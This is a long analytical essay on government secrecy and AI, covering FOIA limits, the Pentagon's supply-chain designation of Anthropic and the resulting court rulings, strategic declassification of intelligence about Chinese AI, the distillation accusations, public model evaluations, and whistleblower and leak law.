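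Journalists and citizens can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified records. Since 1974 judges have been able to inspect withheld records privately and order their release, though they usually accept an agency's sworn explanation for withholding them. A 1959 law separately protects information about the NSA's activities, and the 2018 export act protects much of what companies submit for licences, even if it is unclassified. An agency can also refuse to confirm that a record exists. Even a lawsuit may not produce the key documents, as the Protect Democracy Project found in its suit over the AI testing framework.

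Requests for dates, signatures and totals are more likely to succeed. The House members asked whether the department had sent similar letters to other AI developers. A count of such letters would show the public whether Anthropic's case was unique while revealing almost nothing to China.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went further in court because the government had to defend reasons it had put in writing. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential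 to national security.

Anthropic refused. Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they were cutting the company off, and in March the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials had written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied on the claim that the company could access Claude after delivering it. The government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. It still argued that it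 could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded their authority under the statute.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain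 Risk Designation*. She did not think the law covered an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Defence contractors therefore still have to comply with the designation, despite Anthropic's win in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would grant it.

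### Whether judges know enough

The argument for leaving such decisions to officials is that judges cannot tell how a model will behave. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A judge who wrongly restores a supplier may put soldiers in danger. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, while the United States was fighting a war. It weighed military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

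The two rulings partly support this worry. Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military's version of Claude. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both could be right, since a company may be unable to change a model it has delivered but able to train the next one differently. But someone who read only one opinion would be misled about how much control Anthropic had.

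Officials also make technical mistakes, and the claim about reaching into Claude seems to have been one. They dropped it during a lawsuit that required them to produce a record. Lin also noticed a contradiction that she didn't need to understand machine learning to see. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential days before he called its maker a threat, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

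Court review constrains officials less if judges accept reasons written after the decision. Seventeen former security officials, including the former DNI Avril Haines, urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider partly because Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it. They called this "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Officials who expect lenient judges may just learn to write better memos. Even so, an inspector can check the claims in a signed and dated memo, whereas Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic almost no claims to check.

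Judges lack expertise, so they have good reason to defer to a prediction about what Chinese intelligence would do with Fable, but the Commerce Department should not be exempt from showing that anyone made such a prediction. Congress could remove the exemption for orders against named American companies and let judges appoint technical advisers with clearances, as the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to do since 2015. It would also have to set short deadlines, because the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency request in the Pentagon case, ten days longer than the June order lasted.

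## Releasing intelligence about a rival's progress

Strategic declassification is the release of secret intelligence to change what others believe or do. A president can publish such intelligence whenever it suits him, although courts can rarely make the government reveal it. American officials have recently made detailed public accusations against Chinese AI companies, and readers have to judge them without seeing most of the evidence.

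### From a secret report to a public statement

Suppose analysts judge it "likely" that by the end of 2028 the imaginary Chinese company will have a model able to do most of its own AI research, and the White House wants to make that judgment public.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) explains that the agency that classified a report can declassify it, as can the DNI after consulting the agency's head. The DNI doesn't seem to need the head's agreement, so Jay Clayton, the current DNI, could probably release a CIA report on Chinese AI that the CIA wanted to keep secret. He also has a policy to promote. Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026) reports that he described protecting America's lead in AI as one purpose of his task force.

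The president can release anything the executive branch produced and need not follow a procedure. In July 2003 Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, gave a reporter parts of the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, ten days before the official release. He later testified that George W. Bush had authorised the disclosure.

The Senate Intelligence Committee can also vote to disclose a secret in the public interest. The president then has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the full Senate decides in closed session. The House has a similar rule. Citizens can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification and can appeal a refusal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

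Before a release, reviewers work out what the rival's security officers could learn from it, such as which employees knew a fact and when. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that states often want to expose a rival's violations but hold back because the evidence would reveal how they got it. The agency that runs a human source knows most about the danger to that person, and it also has the strongest interest in refusing the release.

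Reviewers can often release a report's conclusion without revealing its source. National Intelligence University (2024) describes "tearlines", the portions of an intelligence report that officials have approved for disclosure. The example below shows how a hypothetical report might change before public release.

| Reader | Wording | What the reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared congressional committee | "An engineer on the training team reported on 3 March that the model wrote 70 per cent of the code for its successor." | The engineer's position, record and motives |
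| Allied intelligence service | "A source with direct access reported in the spring that the model writes most of the company's research code." | Whether its own sources agree |
| Public | "The company will probably automate most of its AI research by the end of 2028." | Almost nothing before 2028 |

The rewriting protects the engineer but also broadens the claim, because writing code is only part of research. An inspector should compare the versions to determine whether each change hid the source or strengthened the argument.

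A government can release intelligence to a much smaller audience than the public. Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency once it became better at protecting secrets, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became rarer. They warn that the states supplying the intelligence gain subtle leverage. AI has no comparable inspectorate. American officials could brief allied governments instead, but an ally that relies on American intelligence may be slow to contradict it.

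Riemer and Sobelman (2023) argue in *Coercive Disclosure* that a state can also publish intelligence to threaten an adversary and force it to change its plans. One of their cases is Israel's campaign from 2017 against the missile factories of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. They add that the method can fail against a determined opponent or one that doesn't mind outside pressure. Exposure could hurt a Chinese company that sells to American customers, but a military laboratory might respond by moving its work somewhere harder to see.

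Accurate exposure can still backfire. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations shows other states how common cheating is and makes the cheater look more threatening. A public warning that a Chinese company was about to automate its research might similarly persuade every other developer to hurry.

An early release may reach people before the rival gives its own version, and War on the Rocks argues that correcting a false story afterwards is much harder. But early evidence is usually thinner, and officials who have committed themselves in public may resist new information.

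### Four releases compared

| Release | Purpose | Accuracy | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 statements that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles | Deter the Soviets during the Berlin crisis and reassure allies | Correct. The Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready | The "missile gap" faded as an issue, but exposure may have encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba |
| 1962 photographs of missiles in Cuba | Win support for a naval blockade | Correct about the missiles, though Washington badly underestimated Soviet troop numbers | Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after a deal that included a secret American concession |
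| 2003 presentation on Iraq by Colin Powell, the secretary of state | Win support for a war | Wrong on the main weapons claims | The United States invaded without new Security Council approval and found no stockpiles |
| 2021–22 warnings about Ukraine | Deter Russia, spoil its pretexts and unite allies | Correct about the invasion, though officials expected Ukraine to collapse quickly | Russia invaded anyway, and allies imposed sanctions within days |

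In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark because John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap a few months earlier. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech describing American nuclear superiority. He did not mention the spy satellites whose pictures had helped lower the estimate of Soviet missiles, so listeners had to take his word for it. They had some reason to believe him, because the claim embarrassed his own president.

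Releasing the Cuban photographs gave away less than releasing most intelligence would, because the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and knew roughly what its cameras could do. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, needed pictures because he had lost credibility. During the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, he had shown the UN a photograph of a plane that Cuban defectors had supposedly flown, without knowing that the CIA had painted it to look Cuban. Kennedy kept the 1962 discovery secret for six days, which let him decide what to do before he had to respond in public.

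Powell told the Security Council that his facts were based on "solid intelligence". His claim about mobile germ-weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Powell could show only drawings of the vehicles. Analysts in his own department had flagged dozens of weak claims in a draft, some of which stayed in the speech. International inspectors were independently inspecting Iraq for banned weapons at the time, and a month later their nuclear chief told the council that aluminium tubes Powell had cited were probably not for enriching uranium. Nothing obliged Washington to wait for the inspectors, and the invasion began about two weeks later.

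Before Russia invaded Ukraine, anyone could see its military build-up in commercial satellite pictures, but claims about its intentions were harder to test. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Moscow planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman pointed to the information he had just released. No such film appeared, which could mean either that the disclosure stopped the plan or that there was never a plan. According to *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, such disclosures were part of a campaign that began in January 2017, when American agencies publicly blamed Russia for interfering in the 2016 election.

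### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had alleged only that foreigners based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to copy American models (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The trade magazine Security Management asked the White House for more detail and got no reply.

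The September advisory was much more specific. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies listed which models each company had used, for what purpose and by what route. For example, they said MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Specific claims are easier to check, sometimes just by comparing dates. SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models to copying from models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. However, they also argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of copied data. That figure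 was for the original V3, and of the American models on the list, only some versions of GPT-4 are old enough to have been copied for it.

The agencies also said that Moonshot AI had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for a few days in June and again from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks of access. That could have helped with post-training, the last stage of training, which refines how a model does particular tasks. It could hardly have helped build the model's basic abilities. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to architectural changes, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

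American companies own most of the records that could settle the matter, such as account details and requests. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. A neutral auditor could examine a sample without publishing anyone's data.

Later events offer some indirect support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person as saying that better safeguards against copying had helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, one of the accused companies. If losing access slowed the company, the access was presumably valuable. But new American limits on renting chips abroad came in the same month, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

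The agencies wrote only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence of state direction. Other statements were soon less cautious. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* made the stronger claim that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice. On the day of the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

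China's commerce ministry called distillation a common technique and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Companies in both countries could have distilled each other's models.

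The agencies advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that customers wrongly suspected of copying would have no way to know.

### Chips and military ties

Officials have published less about these accusations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel from several departments had approved adding the firms to the Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies can buy from America, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek was accused of helping China's military and intelligence services. If that was true, the public had as much reason to know it in June as after a summit.

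The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that links DeepSeek to efforts to modernise Chinese military health care. The link is weak evidence about the company's intentions, because anyone, including an army hospital, can download its models.

The Department of Homeland Security gave a more testable reason when it barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems on 20 October. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the concern was that users' data could be sent to servers in China, where the government could legally get it. A network engineer can check where an app sends data, but the ban also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open code, which can run entirely on an American computer without sending anything to China.

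In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting advanced chips to China, on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* is mainly about whether the listing will work. An auditor could check the accusation itself by comparing the serial numbers of the chips Megaspeed bought with those in its data centres.

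### Testing Chinese models in public

Evaluations of released models are the best public evidence of a rival's progress, because other people can repeat much of the work. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI published its statistical method and margins of error, committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

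CAISI scored V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on a set of hacking tasks, a software test that CAISI keeps private, and a reasoning test whose questions are not public. Keeping questions private is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating that part of the work. The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate of the gap, putting open Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, according to The Cipher Brief.

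CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. About seven months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had presented the center's first DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates*. Readers will generally learn more from the tables than from the secretary's statement.

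*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came from two governments, the British and the American, instead of one. On a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. K3 took over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, but the testers explained that the network had no defenders. Such tests can't show how far a company has got in private, which is what a president considering sabotage would want to know.

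### One side's case

That assessment of K3 appeared in July, weeks after White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. There may be an innocent explanation, because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model and the British were involved. Still, if CAISI publishes tests of Chinese models but not of American ones, the public will get a distorted comparison even if every published figure is accurate.

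Dudding, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes how presidents selectively declassify information to advance strategic goals and support public-relations campaigns, and how little the law constrains their reasons. A true but partial statement can be harder to rebut than a false one, because rebutting it may require the pages that are still secret.

Publishing dissents would help most. In 2018 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee used its disclosure rule to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Trump allowed the release but at first blocked the Democrats' reply, and the public saw an edited version three weeks after the memo. A rule that any release must include the other side's text on the same day would have prevented the delay. Publishing a dissent can also endanger a source, for example if the dissenting agency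 is the one that runs him, so officials may have to give the reason for the dissent without naming the agency.

Congress has shown that disagreement between agencies and their confidence levels can be made public. In March 2023 it unanimously ordered the DNI to declassify, within 90 days, information on possible links between a Wuhan laboratory and the origin of Covid-19. The ten-page report released in June showed that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin, several agencies favoured natural infection, and the CIA was undecided. Officials had already disclosed that most of these judgments carried low confidence. The DNI still chose the report's contents, and the law's supporters complained that it left out much of what they had asked for.

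Agencies can easily publish a confidence level, but it tends to get lost when others repeat the assessment, as happened with the phrase about the Chinese government's "awareness." Officials who cite an assessment could at least quote its exact wording and say how strong the evidence is.

Outside replication works well for released models but poorly for a report from one engineer. The nearest equivalent for such a report is to have a cleared panel or an allied service examine the evidence. These reviewers can also be wrong. In early 2022, French intelligence thought a full invasion of Ukraine was unlikely, and a government that waited for French agreement would not have warned anyone. A second opinion should therefore accompany a warning but not be able to block it.

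Fixed release dates would discourage officials from publishing only what helps them now. Under the current rules, set out in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), classification ends after ten years if the classifying official sets no date, and the official can choose up to 25. The order also automatically declassifies most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions. These periods are far too long for AI, because a model can be obsolete within a year or two.

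Congress could instead require agencies to release the underlying assessment, including any dissents, one year after officials publicly use an intelligence judgment about a foreign AI company, unless a cleared reviewer outside the agency agrees to a delay. Officials might respond by saying less in public, which would be a loss if they needed to warn of another invasion. An exception for the identity of sources would reduce that risk. The reviewer would also need to see unreleased drafts, because a release deadline doesn't help with documents that nobody knows to request.

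## Reporting wrongdoing from inside: whistleblowers and leaks

Analysts who worked on the drafts of an assessment can see what officials left out of the published version, which its readers cannot. American law gives those analysts a confidential route to Congress. If that route fails, they can go to a newspaper, but giving it classified material is usually a crime.

A hypothetical analyst works on the team that judges how close the Chinese company is to automating its research. On 1 March 2027 the president signs the finding for the sabotage planned for 20 March, relying partly on the team's estimate of "likely". The analyst knows that her manager raised the estimate from "unlikely" without new evidence. He also deleted a paragraph explaining that the company's best test score came from a model that had already seen the questions. She believes he falsified the assessment.

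### The lawful route and its deadlines

A whistleblower can complain to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an investigator inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Federal law (50 U.S.C. 3033) sets out the procedure.

1. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
2. If it does, he sends it to the DNI, who has 7 days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments.
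3. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the analyst may go to the committees herself. She must first tell the DNI, through the inspector general, what she intends to report, and then get the DNI's directions on how to do it securely.

If she files on 1 March and both officials take all the time they are allowed, the committees will receive her complaint on about 22 March, two days after the sabotage begins. But she may immediately tell any committee member or staffer that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it. She can't describe its contents, but a member who has read the finding might ask the right question.

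Her complaint has to describe an "urgent concern", which excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an allegation that her manager is too gloomy about China would probably fail. She needs to allege a serious abuse, a violation of a law or executive order, or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. The deleted paragraph is her best evidence, because it suggests concealment and not just bad judgment. The detailed rules he broke are in Directive 203, which is neither a law nor an executive order, but the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would help her by putting them into a statute.

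The DNI, Jay Clayton, would see the complaint before Congress did, even though he approved the estimate. He can't lawfully hold back a complaint that the inspector general has found credible and sent to him. But he can bar the inspector general from investigating it if he decides that vital national security interests require this, and he must then give the committees his reasons within seven days.

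### How two complaints stalled

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire was due to forward it to Congress by 2 September, but he consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the deadline did not apply because the president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

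Atkinson told the House committee on 9 September that a complaint existed, without describing it. The press reported the story, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September. The House impeached Trump that December and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he was dismissing Atkinson and put him on leave immediately, which defeated much of the purpose of the 30 days' notice the law required.

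In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It also dropped the requirement that the reported activity fall under the DNI's authority. A president who wants to remove the inspector general must now give the committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand, and normally can't put him on leave during that time. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general elsewhere in the government without the required notice, including the Pentagon's, whose office can investigate the NSA. That September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

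Another complaint stalled in 2025 because the law sets no deadline for the DNI's directions to a complainant. An intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that the complaint concerned an NSA intercept of two foreigners discussing someone close to Trump. The complainant's lawyer said that Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had taken a paper copy of the intelligence to the White House chief of staff and bypassed the NSA's normal distribution.

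The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided on 4 June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later she found that the allegation about restricted distribution did not appear credible. The complainant had already asked for directions on approaching Congress. Johnson's office and its successor asked ODNI for those directions at least monthly, according to a letter from the complainant's lawyers that Whistleblower Aid (2026) published. The lawyers say their client didn't learn of Johnson's later decision until February 2026, although the law requires notice within three days.

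On 2 February 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute, Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, took the complaint to the Gang of Eight. Members could read it but had to give it back. In CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, Fox says Gabbard gave final approval on 30 January. He attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of classifying the complaint and a government shutdown. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that Gabbard told Fox in December that she had not known anyone was waiting for her directions.

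The complaint may have been weak. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, read it and agreed that it wasn't credible. Fox, a former Gabbard aide, thought it wasn't urgent but sent it on out of respect for Johnson's decision, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*. Senator Mark Warner said officials had blacked out too much for him to judge. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report itself, ODNI refused, citing executive privilege. By 24 February, 263 days after asking for directions, the complainant still had none, according to Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026).

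ODNI's lawyer argued that the law set no time limit for the directions, and the complainant's lawyers conceded that the argument might be technically right. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would fix this by letting a complainant go to the committees without directions after seven days. The committee's summary describes the clause instead as requiring inspectors general to provide guidance within seven days. The bill's wording is better for the complainant because it does not depend on anyone's cooperation, though she would still have to find a secure room and someone cleared to hear the complaint.

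A lawyer for the NSA whistleblowers Edward Snowden and Thomas Drake calls the system an "abject failure" in Salon's *Tulsi Gabbard's conflict of interest — and hypocrisy* (2026). That is a little strong, since the 2019 and 2026 complaints both eventually reached some members of Congress. But publicity seems to have helped the first and may have helped the second, and the law bars courts from reviewing how the DNI or inspector general handles a complaint.

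### Protection from reprisal

Under 50 U.S.C. 3234, officials may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an intelligence employee for a lawful disclosure, such as one to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. Under 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), they may not revoke her clearance for it. The main weakness is enforcement. Congress left enforcement of section 3234 to the president, so she can't simply sue as many private employees could. She can appeal a clearance decision within her agency and later ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. Section 3341(j) gives her no right to sue over the merits of the decision.

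A whistleblower may also need a lawyer who has a security clearance if she wants to discuss the details. Mark Zaid, one of the lawyers in the 2025 case, had to go to court to recover his clearance.

Contractors can use the same route to Congress, according to ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. Congress extended section 3234 to their employees in 2018. But an agency can tell a contractor that it no longer needs a particular engineer, and she would have to prove that her complaint was the reason, even though the agency would hold most of the evidence.

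A whistleblower's choice of audience also matters. In May 2026 James Erdman testified publicly about Covid-19 to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, according to a statement by Paul, Johnson and Erdman (2026). He called himself a whistleblower and said he was supporting an administration order. An analyst whose evidence undermines a president's case for sabotage would probably get fewer invitations from a committee that the president's party controls.

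If she goes to a reporter, she loses the protection of both statutes and risks prosecution. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. The act has no defence for disclosures made in the public interest, and judges have generally excluded evidence of a leaker's motives. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018 for sending a news site one report on Russian hacking.

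The Senate bill would also abolish the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offences. If these include leaks to the press, a leaker could face charges decades later. Another clause would require agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution, which might expose a referral that followed a complaint.

### Employees of AI companies

An engineer at an AI company may know things that affect national security without having a clearance or a government job. Her employer's methods are trade secrets, and she has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. Weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking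 for the right to warn about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | AI companies' employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and serious dangers to public safety or national security | Introduced in May 2025. Neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year, and it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first |
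| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and the 2019 whistleblower directive | Anyone through the EU's anonymous reporting tool, with protection for people who learn of breaches through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Tool open since November 2025, with protection due to apply from August 2026 |

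The American bill is the broadest on national security, since it covers reports of weak security against foreign theft. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive whistleblowers' rights. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower monthly. But it protects only staff with safety duties, so a programmer without them who found evidence of a dangerous fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of law.

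None of these laws fits the case of an engineer who helps run the NSA's hacking test on her company's model and thinks the agency rigged the test. SB 53 covers what developers do, and the EU rules leave national security to member states. The inspector general can accept a complaint from anyone, but the law guarantees confidentiality and protection from reprisals only to people who work for the intelligence agencies or, in some cases, their contractors. If her company only volunteered its model for testing, she may not belong to either group.

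Under a 2016 law, an engineer in San Francisco can give trade secrets in confidence to an American official to report a suspected crime. Using the EU's reporting tool may be riskier for her. A Senate bill would make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the United States without authorisation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the bill passes without an exception for such reports, she might break the law by uploading company documents to Brussels.

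### Whether anyone should leak

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that courts and legislators are poorly placed to judge whether secrecy is justified, because they depend on the executive for information. An unauthorised disclosure may therefore be the only way for the public to learn of an abuse. But nobody elected the leaker, who may be mistaken, partisan or vengeful, and the public can't easily judge an anonymous leaker's motives. Sagar therefore argues that a leaker should have clear and convincing evidence of wrongdoing, avoid disproportionate harm to public safety, reveal as little as possible, and be willing to be named.

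The law professor David Pozen asks in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) why governments condemn leaks but rarely punish them. He counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaking to the media in nearly a century. He argues that senior officials benefit from leaks. They often plant secrets in the press themselves, and a planted story works best when readers can't distinguish it from a genuine leak. If the government punished every unauthorised leaker, readers would know that any unpunished disclosure was a plant. Tolerating some leaks also relieves pressure to reform a system that classifies too much.

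Pozen's account suggests that leaks about a rival's AI will lean towards what senior officials want the public to believe. An official who tells a reporter that China is close to a breakthrough may be helping his superiors, and is probably less likely to face charges than an analyst who contradicts them by saying the estimate is false. Enforcement is uneven even among senior officials. General James Cartwright pleaded guilty in the Stuxnet leak investigation but then received a pardon.

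Sagar's conditions are sensible but hard for her to meet. She can show that her manager deleted a paragraph, but she may not know whether a compartment she can't access holds the evidence that justified "likely". Telling the press could also warn the company and endanger people working on the operation. She would do much better to reach one cleared member of Congress before 20 March.

### Snowden

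Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The first story revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the content. A secret court had approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it.

That approval made the inspector general a poor route, since officials could answer that the programme was legal. Public checks had also failed. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. In March Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the DNI, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but could not say so in public.

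In January 2014 a federal privacy board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection and made the NSA request particular records from phone companies. The act also required the government to publish important rulings of the surveillance court, at least in summary. Snowden had also exposed the surveillance of foreigners' messages through American internet companies. Congress changed much less about that power and renewed it in 2018 and 2024.

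Clapper called Snowden's leak the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history and said terrorists were changing how they communicated. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden's supporters dispute the figure and say he gave journalists far fewer. The government's damage assessments remain mostly secret, so the public has largely had to trust officials' claims about the harm.

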